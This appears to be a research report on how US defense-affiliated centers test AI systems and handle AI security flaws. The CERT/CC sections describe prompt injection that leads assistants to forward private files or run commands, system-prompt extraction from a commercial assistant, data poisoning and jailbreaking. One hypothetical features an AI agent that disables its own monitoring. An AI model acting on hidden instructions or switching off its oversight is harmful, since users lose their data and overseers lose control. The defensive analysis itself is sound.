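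Since 2025 the SEI has promoted the method widely. In the SEI podcast *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2025), Schulker and Walsh discussed language models that search the web, where an attacker can leave hostile instructions for them to find. The SEI's incident response team handles reports of such flaws. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) covers CAST, a related method that works backward from an accident. The SEI (2026) presented STPA again in an April webcast. SERC (2025), a Pentagon-sponsored university research center, cited Schulker's presentation in a case study on testing an AI-enabled system. The case study's list of critical hazards includes poor output that goes undetected and users who rely on the system too much or too little.

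Program offices buy many of their AI systems from companies, so they need to judge work done by others. At an SEI workshop on AI acquisition, practitioners said they had trouble telling AI products apart. The SEI's summary also gives guidance on when to use AI and how to match a tool to a mission, much like the first practice on the 2019 list. Other SEI staff have written about evaluating language models that summarize text for high-stakes uses. They have also helped the Air Force's data and AI office look for unrecognized technical talent among its own people.

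The testing tools could also help buyers. MLTE produces evidence that developers can share with the people who buy a model or build it into a larger system, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Establishing the Practice of Integrated T&E for ML Capabilities* (2024). A contract for the fence drone could include the scenarios as requirements, and the government could keep its own test images that the vendor never sees. If the vendor chose the images, the buyer would learn little from the report about how well the classifier performs at the base.

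### Do the practices produce better systems?

The best evidence concerns MLTE, but it is limited. In 2023 Maffey and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed an initial empirical evaluation. By 2024 several teams had adopted the tool at an organization that builds mostly computer vision and prediction models for use in the field. Many of its models had been failing during integration, testing and operations. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that with MLTE, developers and product owners found more of the relevant requirements, reused their test code, and caught failures in testing that would otherwise have appeared in service.

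These benefits are plausible, but Brower-Sinning and colleagues don't count the models or the failures before and after, and they don't name the organization. Carnegie Mellon University names the Army's AI Integration Center as a user and reports "very positive feedback and results", but the center helped develop MLTE. If the center is the unnamed organization, all of the published feedback comes from a group with a stake in the tool's success.

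STPA has some independent support. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI cases and found that it needed only a few changes. This shows that analysts can use the method on AI, but not that doing so makes systems safer. The SEI's podcast description goes beyond the evidence when it calls STPA "uniquely suitable" for the complexity of AI. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, mention another established method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences. None of the SEI's published exercises compares the two methods on the same AI system.

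Hong and colleagues also observe that people who build machine learning products seldom try to anticipate hazards. If that is true of defense contractors, even a mediocre method might help just by making a team spend a few days thinking about what could go wrong. A useful study would have to separate that effect from STPA's own merits, perhaps by giving a second team the same number of days and no particular method.

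For a simpler first study of MLTE, the Army center could publish how many of its models failed during integration in the two years before it adopted the tool and in the two years after. The comparison would be rough because other things, including the models, would have changed in that time, but it would be the first public data on whether any of the SEI's AI engineering practices reduces failures.

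## How does the Software Engineering Institute handle security flaws in AI?

Even careful developers release products with flaws, and outsiders often find them. The SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the reporting and repair of software flaws since 1988, and it now does the same for AI. This work fits the "robust and secure" pillar of AI engineering, though it began about 30 years before the pillar existed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency, sponsors CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database*, which covers wireless earbuds and video games as well as products the military might buy.

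### From a private report to a public notice

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as anything about a system that makes it possible to break a security policy, even an unwritten one such as the expectation that strangers can't read a user's email. Suppose a researcher discovers that a video player runs hidden code when someone opens a certain kind of damaged file. If she publishes this at once, attackers can use the flaw before the manufacturer repairs it, but if she keeps quiet, the manufacturer may never repair it and an attacker may find it too.

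Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise that gives the vendor some time to prepare a repair before anyone publishes the details of a flaw. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor or to CERT/CC, which can look for other companies whose products share it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Some vendors stop answering. The researcher may then publish alone, although CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* recommends sending the vendor a draft first.

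A published flaw normally has a number in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the nonprofit MITRE manages. SEI researchers explained why this number matters in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). Federal civilian agencies generally had to patch only the flaws that had one. Commercial scanning programs also tended to look up each product's version in the catalog, so an organization could easily overlook a flaw without a number.

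Spring and colleagues also distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but reduces the harm or makes an attack harder. Blocking suspicious files before they reach the video player, for example, is a mitigation. For some of the most important flaws in AI, developers have only mitigations.

### Which flaws can developers patch?

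| Kind of flaw | Illustration | Usual remedy | Can developers patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug in AI software | A program saves code from the internet before asking the user's permission | Correct the program and release an update | Usually |
| Poisoned training data | An attacker slips mislabeled pictures of tanks into a training set | Find and remove the pictures, then retrain | Sometimes, at considerable cost |
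| Input crafted to mislead a model | A painted pattern makes a classifier take a tank for a bus | Train on similar patterns, add a second sensor | Only against particular attacks |
| Instructions hidden in text | An email tells an AI assistant to forward private files | Limit what the assistant can do without permission | The surrounding software, but not the model's underlying weakness |

The existing system handles ordinary bugs well. Of 15 entries that CERT/CC published between August 7 and September 16, 2026, three concerned AI products. One of these, listed in the table's first row, was a bug in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models. The library's developers can fix it by correcting the order of two steps in the program, and users can install the new version.

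When poisoned data causes a flaw in a model, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They have to work out which training examples caused the flaw, and they may have bought the data or taken it from the web. Even if they retrain the model successfully, other developers may have copied the old version and built it into their own products.

Inputs crafted to fool a model are even harder to handle, because the weakness lies in gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a model. In a note on classifiers trained this way, CERT/CC warned that an adversary who can interact with one can always fool it, though how much interaction this takes is often unclear. A classifier's mistake matters far more in a weapon than in a photo album.

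CERT/CC then had to ask whom to notify. The mathematicians who described gradient descent don't run the products that use it and couldn't repair them by publishing another paper. The products' developers could at least add mitigations, but nobody has a list of those developers. There is a precedent in cryptography, where a weakness in the MD5 algorithm received a CVE number. But programmers could replace MD5 with stronger algorithms, while developers of modern image classifiers have no comparable substitute for gradient descent.

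Hidden instructions, or prompt injection, work because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) attributes these attacks to a basic limitation of current models. The danger increases when the model can act, as it can with MS-Agent, software for building AI agents that can run commands on a computer. CERT/CC published a note on MS-Agent in March 2026. According to VPNCentral's *MS-Agent vulnerability could let attackers hijack AI agents and run system commands*, attackers could get past the software's default safety checks, so a hidden instruction in a document might lead an agent to run a harmful command. Developers can improve the checks, but another document could still mislead the model. Denying the agent any command that could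 do serious damage is more dependable, but it also makes the agent less useful.

### The Librarian, from report to remedy

The Librarian is a commercial AI assistant that manages email, calendars and documents. Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard reported several flaws in it. According to CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026), CERT/CC notified the vendor on November 6, 2025, and published its note 71 days later, on January 16, 2026.

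The most serious flaws involved a tool that fetched web pages. The assistant's requests came from the company's own systems, so they could reach internal pages that outsiders should not see. Anyone with an account could exploit this to scan the internal network, list the programs running there, and retrieve a login page for the company's backend system. Web applications had this kind of flaw long before language models existed. The tool's listed flaws have four CVE numbers. The vendor blocked the tool from retrieving dangerous content, moved web retrieval to an outside service, and retired the affected tools.

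Two other flaws exposed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A user could ask the assistant to put the prompt in an image or add it to a document. CERT/CC gave these flaws its own tracking numbers, but they have no CVE numbers. The vendor said that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. The vendor could argue that its policy never promised to keep the prompt secret. That argument is reasonable if the prompt contains no passwords and no safeguard depends on hiding it. CERT/CC still warned that the prompt flaws could make the AI take unintended actions. Both sides could agree on what counted as a repair for the fetching tool. The prompt was harder because they first had to agree on what the product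 was supposed to protect.

### The AI Security Incident Response Team

The SEI formed the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023 to analyze and respond to threats and incidents involving AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes a scope that ranges from consumer platforms to defense, and directs people to CERT/CC's existing reporting form. The team began partial operations in August and full operations in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It combines incident response with tools for finding vulnerabilities, a process for managing them and a service that tracks threats. Machine learning specialists work alongside network engineers and system administrators because a strange answer from a model might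 come from its training, its data or the server it runs on.

Outsiders can see only part of the team's caseload. In an interview with Federal News Network, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, the head of the SEI's CERT division described numerous reports of attacks on data supply chains, algorithms, hardware and software. Attackers were also scanning AI systems for information about their models. All of the reports were under embargo at the time. For a broader count in *Patch, track, repeat*, the security research group Cisco Talos searched the CVE catalog by keyword and found that AI-related entries rose from 168 in 2024 to 330 in 2025. It cautioned that such data omit risks like jailbreaking, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its restrictions.

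At a security conference in 2024, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill of the SEI presented eight lessons from the team's work. The main one was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. They occur throughout a system, so investigators have to look well beyond the model. The two wanted AI developers to learn secure programming, and they wanted existing security procedures to be adapted to AI rather than replaced. They acknowledged that the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to diagnose a fault and decide how urgent it is. McIlvenny expected that at least 20 percent of the team's structure would have to change.

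*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues the opposite, that applying existing disclosure methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". It lists questions that ordinary disclosure doesn't settle, such as who must take ownership of a flaw and how a developer can share enough information without giving away a valuable model or dataset. The gradient descent note supports this criticism, because CERT/CC found no obvious owner for the flaw. The Librarian case supports the SEI, because its most dangerous part was an old kind of bug and the vendor was willing to cooperate. The SEI's position therefore looks right for the software around a model but much weaker for the model itself.

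Another lesson was to have red teams attack a system throughout its development, when a serious weakness is easier to correct. The SEI's later drone wargame supports this advice. But even if a red team tries 500 hidden instructions and none work, a small change in wording might produce one that does.

The two also said in 2024 that tools for identifying vulnerabilities weren't good enough yet. Language models have since become very good at finding flaws in ordinary code, and more of the difficulty is now in deciding which findings matter. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organizations search their software for flaws with the company's models. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the project produced more than 23,000 findings, which led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. After a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) described growing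 pressure on the people who check reports, repair flaws and assign numbers.

### FLARE-AI

Flaws in AI often carry over between products. A prompt that gets one company's chatbot to ignore its rules may work on several others, but a researcher usually has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, which differed in what they accepted, what they asked and whether they shared reports. CERT/CC's form covered any product and was one of three that allowed anonymous reports, but it accepted only vulnerabilities and had 13 required fields.

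Their alternative, Flaw Reporting for AI (FLARE-AI), went online on July 1, 2026. McIlvenny and Gregory Strom, an SEI software engineer, were among the paper's coauthors. The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw or incident, and its form has six required fields. It asks what kind of problem the person found and shows only the relevant questions. The person can download the finished report or choose organizations to receive it.

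Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it through VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report there and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can then issue CVE numbers and public notes. Using VINCE has an advantage over writing to one company, because the staff can check whether other products have the same weakness.

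The system was still a demonstration at its launch. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organizations were receiving reports through it. They estimated that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. Saving that time should encourage researchers to report flaws, but more reports will mean more work for reviewers, so the benefit depends partly on how many CERT/CC and the companies can handle.

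### Harm without an attacker

A classifier that fails to recognize people in snow and an AI agent that turns off its own monitoring to finish a task can both cause harm without an attacker. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability doesn't require an attacker, and Spring and colleagues include design decisions and changes in the environment among the possible causes. The agent would arguably qualify because it violated a security policy, but the classifier probably would not unless someone could exploit its weakness to get past a guard.

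AISIRT's working definition is narrower. McIlvenny told the 2024 conference that it covered traditional software vulnerabilities, weaknesses that adversaries can exploit in machine learning, and flaws that lead to combined attacks on AI and computer networks. That could leave out a large share of the harm. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021, and 95 percent of them involved no attacker. The analysis predates today's language models, and companies may keep successful attacks out of the news, but accidents would probably still outnumber attacks after a generous correction.

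*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposed a separate process for flaws, which it defined as unexpected behavior outside a model's intended purpose and scope. FLARE-AI uses a similarly broad category, so a person could use it to report the classifier and send the report to an incident database. A broader form makes such problems easier to report, but CERT/CC still has to decide whether they belong in its own process.

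A repair would also be harder to confirm. After a company patches The Librarian's web tool, testers can repeat the original request and see whether it still works. But an agent that disables its monitoring once in 1,000 tasks might behave well in the next hundred even if nobody had fixed it. By the same calculation as for the uncrewed truck, testers would need about 2,300 tasks without a failure to be 90 percent confident that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000.

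CERT/CC gives vendors time before publishing a flaw, partly because attackers also read public notices. But if an AI agent misbehaves without an attacker's involvement, the delay leaves its users exposed when they could be restricting its permissions. A military drone that can't recognize people in snow is a harder case. Its operators need an immediate warning, but an enemy who read a public notice would know to approach in snow.

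## What does Lincoln Laboratory build and study for the Air Force?

IDA usually delivers a report or a briefing, while Lincoln Laboratory more often delivers a prototype, such as a sensor, a program or a set of data. The government can try out the prototype, and a company can later turn it into a product. Testing a prototype can settle questions that a study can't. For example, a team can find out whether a cargo plane can navigate without GPS by putting the equipment on one, while an analyst can only estimate the answer. But a prototype often works only when its inventors are there to adjust it, and the people who built it are the wrong people to judge whether the military should buy it.

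### The AI Accelerator

Lincoln Laboratory does much of its public AI work for the Air Force in partnership with the rest of MIT. In 2019, the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, signed a cooperative agreement with MIT to set up an AI Accelerator on MIT's campus. Ten three-year projects with 15 lines of research began in January 2020, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator. They renewed the agreement in 2024 for another five years, and the number of projects has since passed 20. The accelerator's published history does not include a budget.

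The agreement is separate from the contract under which MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory. Campus professors lead the projects, and laboratory staff work with them. In mid-2026 the accelerator's project list had 15 teams and named a laboratory lead for 14 of them. The other team studies how explanations can help people rely on a machine to the right degree. The laboratory has done its own research on that subject, using card games.

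Service members join the accelerator's research teams. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* reported 12 active-duty troops and four reservists in the early years, alongside about 140 faculty members, researchers and students. The service members included pilots, weather officers and intelligence officers, and three of the reservists ran AI companies in civilian life. Each worked on one or two projects, wrote some of the code, and told the researchers how someone in the field would use the result. The accelerator also took in Air Force and Space Force program managers for four months at a time to write advice on buying machine learning.

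Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the accelerator's Air Force director, said every project needed a civilian use as well as a military one. That rule probably helps explain why so much of the work is public and so little of it concerns weapons.

### Navigating by the Earth's magnetic field

An aircraft that loses GPS, perhaps to enemy jamming, can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up the aircraft's accelerations and turns. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. Magnetic navigation can correct the drift by measuring the magnetic field along the aircraft's path and matching it to a surveyed map of magnetic differences in the Earth's crust. This is very hard to jam from a distance because the field from a magnetic source weakens with the cube of the distance.

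The main obstacle to magnetic navigation is the aircraft's own magnetism. *Signal Enhancement for Magnetic Navigation Challenge Problem* (Gnadt, Belarge and colleagues, 2020) puts the Earth's main field at 25 to 65 microtesla and the useful variations in the field from the crust at about a hundredth of that. Survey planes carry the sensor on a three-meter boom behind the tail, away from the engine and wiring. A boom is impractical on most military aircraft, so the sensor has to go inside, where the interference is much stronger.

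Engineers usually subtract the interference with the Tolles-Lawson model, which divides the aircraft's field into three parts:

*B*(aircraft) = **a** + **b** *B*(Earth) + **c** × (rate of change of *B*(Earth))

The term **a** describes the airframe's permanent magnetism, **b** the magnetism the Earth's field induces in it, and **c** the currents that arise in its metal as it turns. Engineers estimate the coefficients from a calibration flight with many rolls and turns. But the model treats the aircraft as rigid, so it cannot account for a flap that moves or a pump that switches on. A neural network can learn some of the remaining interference from the sensors and from records of the aircraft's electric currents.

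The 2020 paper, half of whose authors worked at Lincoln Laboratory, released measurements from a Cessna flying near Ottawa with one sensor on a tail boom and four in the cabin. It invited others to remove the interference from the cabin signals. It warned participants not to train on the GPS readings, since a network could use them to score well without learning to remove the interference. It also held back one stretch of flight for judging the entries.

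In May 2023 the team tried the method on a C-17 transport during three flights to Edwards Air Force Base in California. With the help of earlier C-17 data, the network trained in minutes on an ordinary laptop during the flight. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *MagNav Project Successfully Demonstrates Real-Time Magnetic Navigation* describes this as the first real-time demonstration on a Pentagon aircraft. It does not give the method's accuracy, which it leaves to a technical report for the government.

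The Cessna data help outsiders judge how well such methods work. Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues (2026), who work at Airbus and a Norwegian university, used an 87-minute flight from the collection in *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration*. By the end of the flight, inertial navigation alone was off by 422 meters. An earlier method by Gnadt did far better, but it needed a calibration flight and 12 hours of flight data to train the network beforehand. Hager and colleagues' system learned the aircraft's magnetism from scratch during the flight. The errors below are root-mean-square averages over the flight.

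| Cabin sensor | Average interference (nanotesla) | Error with Gnadt's pre-trained method | Error when learning from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 1,150 | 32 m | 42 m |
| 4 | About 250 | 37 m | 37 m |
| 5 | About 100 | 18 m | 14 m |

A transport could reach its airfield with errors of this size, though GPS is normally several times more accurate. The method is not yet in routine use. Hager and colleagues still describe calibration flights and advance training as a barrier to deployment, and their system needs the first 50 to 100 kilometers of a flight to settle. The accelerator intended to bring the method into use through a company, SandboxAQ, which flew its own quantum magnetometer on the C-17 flights. In mid-2026, the accelerator did not list magnetic navigation among its projects.

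### Air-Guardian and shared control

The accelerator helped pay for Air-Guardian, a system meant to detect when a pilot reading one display misses a danger on another, and to take over some of the flying. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. A neural network computes flight commands from camera images, and another algorithm produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of each image that most influenced the network. The system compares the map with the pilot's gaze. If they match, the pilot keeps control, and otherwise the system intervenes.

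*Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the guardian with a simulated airplane and a real four-rotor drone. According to MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation*, the guardian made flights less risky and reached its targets more often, but the article gives no figures. It credits MIT's computer science laboratory. Lincoln Laboratory's role is clearer in the accelerator's current Guardian project, which has a lead from Lincoln Laboratory and aims more broadly to suggest actions to people in surprising situations.

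When a pilot and Air-Guardian focus on different things, either may be right. If the pilot spots a type of glider that was not in the network's training data, the system could take control from the only one who has noticed the danger. Pilots also need to know when the system has taken over, and feedback on Air-Guardian included a suggestion to add a simple bar showing this.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a separate project that tested shared control during a week of flights on the X-62, a modified F-16, with the Air Force's Test Pilot School. The software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set safety limits. It doesn't rely on an estimate of what the pilot has noticed, so testers can check directly whether it keeps the aircraft within those limits. But it doesn't protect against dangers the limits don't cover.

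### Public challenges

Researchers tend to work on problems for which someone has already prepared good data, so the accelerator publishes datasets with a defined task and a way of scoring the answers. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) describes the first set, and 18 of its 42 authors came from Lincoln Laboratory. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) covers seven newer or continuing challenges. In one of them, three teams of MIT students trained a simulated robot to search a virtual campus building for "pizza", and the winning team found 86 targets in 100 attempts.

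One of the more serious challenges is to recover a radio signal when another transmitter is using the same frequency. Standard methods treat the unwanted signal as random noise, although it usually has a structure that a neural network can learn. The organizers tested neural networks on interference from a 5G signal. When the interference and noise together were about 63 times as strong as the wanted signal, their best network got roughly one bit in 1,000 wrong, while a conventional method got at least one in ten wrong. They recorded the 5G signal over a cable, so a receiver in the field might do worse.

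Another dataset, TorNet, contains more than 200,000 radar samples from nine years of storms, including many that looked like tornadoes but were not. A neural network trained on it detected tornadoes more accurately than the algorithms forecasters use. The Air Force has an interest in this work because the tornado threat has grown in the Southeast, where the Pentagon has several bases. Prothmann and colleagues do not report that forecasters have adopted the network.

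The satellite challenge is the most useful for anyone interested in testing. Participants had to detect when a satellite in high orbit changed its behavior, for example by starting to drift, and identify the type of engine it used to hold its position. Lincoln Laboratory helped simulate 2,000 six-month trajectories, and the organizers added 402 from real satellites. Laboratory staff also work on the wider project to track objects in space. It was the Space Force's only accelerator project when Foy (2024) wrote *Accelerating Fielding of Artificial Intelligence Programs with the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*.

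Of 126 registered teams, 35 submitted solutions. The winning team scored 0.95 out of 1 on the public test but 0.81 on a private test that it could not see in advance. A difference in the data may explain the drop. The private test had 372 real trajectories and 130 simulated ones, while the 1,900 trajectories in the public data included, by subtraction, only about 30 real ones. The teams therefore trained their programs mostly on simulated satellites and were tested mostly on real ones, whose records are noisier. Prothmann and colleagues also name this mismatch as a weakness. If the organizers had drawn both tests from the simulator, the winning program would have looked considerably better than it was.

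### Making models robust

A robust model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data, whether the cause is bad weather or an enemy. Several accelerator projects with leads from the laboratory aim for this robustness. The radio team wants receivers that withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidental interference. Another team wants language models that are truthful, do not leak secrets and "cannot be attacked". The last goal is too ambitious because hidden instructions can still mislead every current kind of language model, but the team's narrower work on keeping sensitive information from leaking could be useful even if that goal isn't met. The laboratory has also written software for the Pentagon's shared testing toolkit.

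The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) noted that making a system more robust can reduce its accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier recognizes 95 percent of ordinary images but only 20 percent of images that an enemy has altered. After training on altered images, it recognizes 88 percent of the ordinary ones and 60 percent of the altered ones. The retrained classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if the enemy alters more than about 15 percent of the images. Nobody knows beforehand what share the enemy will alter, and an enemy who learns about the defense can try a different alteration. The National Academies' committee found that defenses trained on known attacks do not work well against new ones.

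The committee also thought that some researchers exaggerate the danger. Many published attacks assume that the attacker has unrestricted access to the model, which is unlikely for a military system with ordinary security. The assumption is more realistic for a model the military downloads from the internet, since the enemy can download it too.

### A proof about avoiding collisions

Robustness tests can only sample the possible inputs, but for one small system, researchers proved things about all of them. Lincoln Laboratory helped develop ACAS X, a successor to the system that warns airliners of an impending collision. A version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to stay on course. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table.

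The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it using less than three megabytes in total. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of those encounters produced a failure, the formula used for the uncrewed truck would put the failure rate below about 1.5 in a million with 90 percent confidence, but only for encounters like the simulated ones.

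*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to prove properties of the networks instead. Each network has 300 artificial neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once a computer knows which neurons are passing numbers on, it can reduce the network to linear equations and determine whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden answer. But 300 neurons with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of them by considering both states of a neuron only when it has to. It often had to do this for only about a tenth of the neurons before the equations determined the rest.

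| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, never advise carrying on (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, rate carrying on well enough | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, never rate carrying on as the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35, though researchers later judged this acceptable |
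| With large vertical separation, never advise a sharp turn | No answer in time for the one network checked |
| With large vertical separation after a gentle left turn, advise only carrying on or the same turn | False for the one network checked |

A proof of the property in the first row covers every position and speed in the stated range, including ones no tester would think to try. Because the networks were small, public and built for a real purpose, they became a standard test for other verification methods. Papers on certification, such as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, were still citing this work in 2026.

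But the proof covers a single answer from the network, and avoiding a collision takes a series of them. A network could satisfy the rule in the first row by advising a left turn one second and a right turn the next, and the aircraft would fly more or less straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined whole encounters. They started from positions in which two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backward one second at a time to see whether the network's advice could have led there from a safe distance. They found that in some cases it could, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

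Their result applies to the early prototype and does not show that the system in the official ACAS Xu standard of 2020 is unsafe. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved whole encounters safe for similar networks, provided that the aircraft stayed within certain limits on their movement. With looser limits, unsafe encounters became possible.

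Even a proof about a whole encounter does not cover a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignores the advice. The proving software can also be wrong. Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, and its developers acknowledged that they could not rule out resulting errors. Someone also has to choose the right properties to prove, and people in the laboratory's capture-the-flag experiment were bad at judging such specifications.

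Proving anything comparable about a classifier that looks for tanks would be much harder. Each collision-avoidance network takes five numbers, such as distance and speed, and an engineer can use them to define exactly what "directly ahead" means, but nobody can write down which combinations of a million pixels show a tank. Researchers can prove that small changes to one picture won't alter the classifier's answer, but this doesn't show that the answer was right.

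### Could the Air Force field any of this?

The Air Force had asked the National Academies' committee to study the testing of AI. In 2023 the committee concluded that the service "cannot presently successfully incorporate AI-based solutions" and would remain unable to do so without much better testing. The service's AI projects had been research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems, and none had gone through the normal process for buying a major weapon. Teams mostly followed sound commercial practice, but each invented its own tests. No one below the secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change that across the department.

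The C-17 demonstration required the equipment to work on only a few flights, with its developers close at hand. To put it on every transport, the Air Force would have to decide how accurate it must be, test it over poorly mapped ground and with different cargo, and retest it whenever the network changed. A prototype laboratory can help with that work, but another organization has to set the requirements and judge the results.

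The committee recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, setting up red teams to attack AI systems, and tracking people with AI testing skills throughout their careers. It also noted that the Pentagon's operational testing office had not yet published formal guidance on AI, and expected it to do so. The developmental testing office has since published its two guidebooks. Testers outside that office know of at least one, since *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites the guidebook on AI-enabled systems. But the operational testing office lost at least half of its civilian positions in 2025.

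Training has improved. In August 2025, students from the Air Force's Test Pilot School spent two weeks at MIT, where they programmed small self-driving cars and applied machine learning to problems such as spotting anomalies in flight tests. Epperly and Rodriguez (2025), in *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*, report that the school plans to send every class to a similar course, at MIT in summer and Stanford in winter. Two weeks is long enough for a test pilot to learn what to ask a developer about training data, but designing the tests for a system like the one on the C-17 would require people who do that work nearly full time.

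## What have the centers done for the Pentagon's chief AI office?

The National Academies' committee found that each Air Force team working on AI had invented its own tests. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has tried to give the whole department common tests, and Lincoln Laboratory wrote some of the software for them. IDA and CNA had dealings with the office's predecessor, but there is less public evidence of what they did for it.

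### From the JAIC to the research office

The Pentagon created the chief AI office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), in 2018. The JAIC's own testers checked every AI product it developed. In May 2020 the JAIC reported that its testers had recently bought a test harness for a logistics project. The harness ran vendors' models on representative data and measured their accuracy, and the team hoped to offer it to testers across the department. In February 2021 the JAIC sought companies to provide more testing, with a spending ceiling of more than $249 million, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

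The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), reached full operating capability on June 1, 2022. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called this a demotion. They argued that the Pentagon had made the CDAO equal to the research office to keep prototypes from stalling before they reached users. They feared that under the research chief, its tools would have to go through the normal, slow budget process. Pentagon officials said the move would add no layers of review.

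Radha Plumb used to run the CDAO, so she was defending her old office. Her best evidence is a command-and-control program that the office led. It had a basic working version after 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. Even so, Congress limited the program's funds until the department supplied a framework for guiding investments and measuring results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

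The move also put the CDAO under the official who sponsors the SEI and oversees the developmental testing office, which paid for most of IDA's early papers on autonomy. That could make it easier for the CDAO to use the two centers' work.

### Which center did what?

Lincoln Laboratory's role is the best documented. In *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (2024), Hamilton, Botkin and five colleagues, all at the laboratory, describe a software library for testing AI that they were building with CDAO money. The library is very probably MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), whose documentation is on one of the laboratory's websites. MAITE is part of the CDAO's shared toolkit, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), according to JATIC's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists 11 tools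 in the kit and credits two of them to "MIT". The other nine came from companies such as IBM and Kitware.

IDA's part is harder to establish. *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021), by the JAIC's then head of testing, lists the organizations working on each testing problem. IDA appears under human-machine teaming, assurance cases and sequential test design, in which testers use early results to choose the next test. It is the only organization listed for a framework on the effectiveness of trustworthy autonomy. But Pinelis did not say who paid for this work, and IDA had been studying the same subjects for the Pentagon's two testing offices. The JAIC may have used work those offices had already paid for.

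IDA's link to the developmental testing office is clearer. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), both of IDA, presented that office's February 2025 guidebook at a public webinar and invited people to help with a second version. David Sparrow had helped write IDA's 2018 papers on why autonomy is hard to test.

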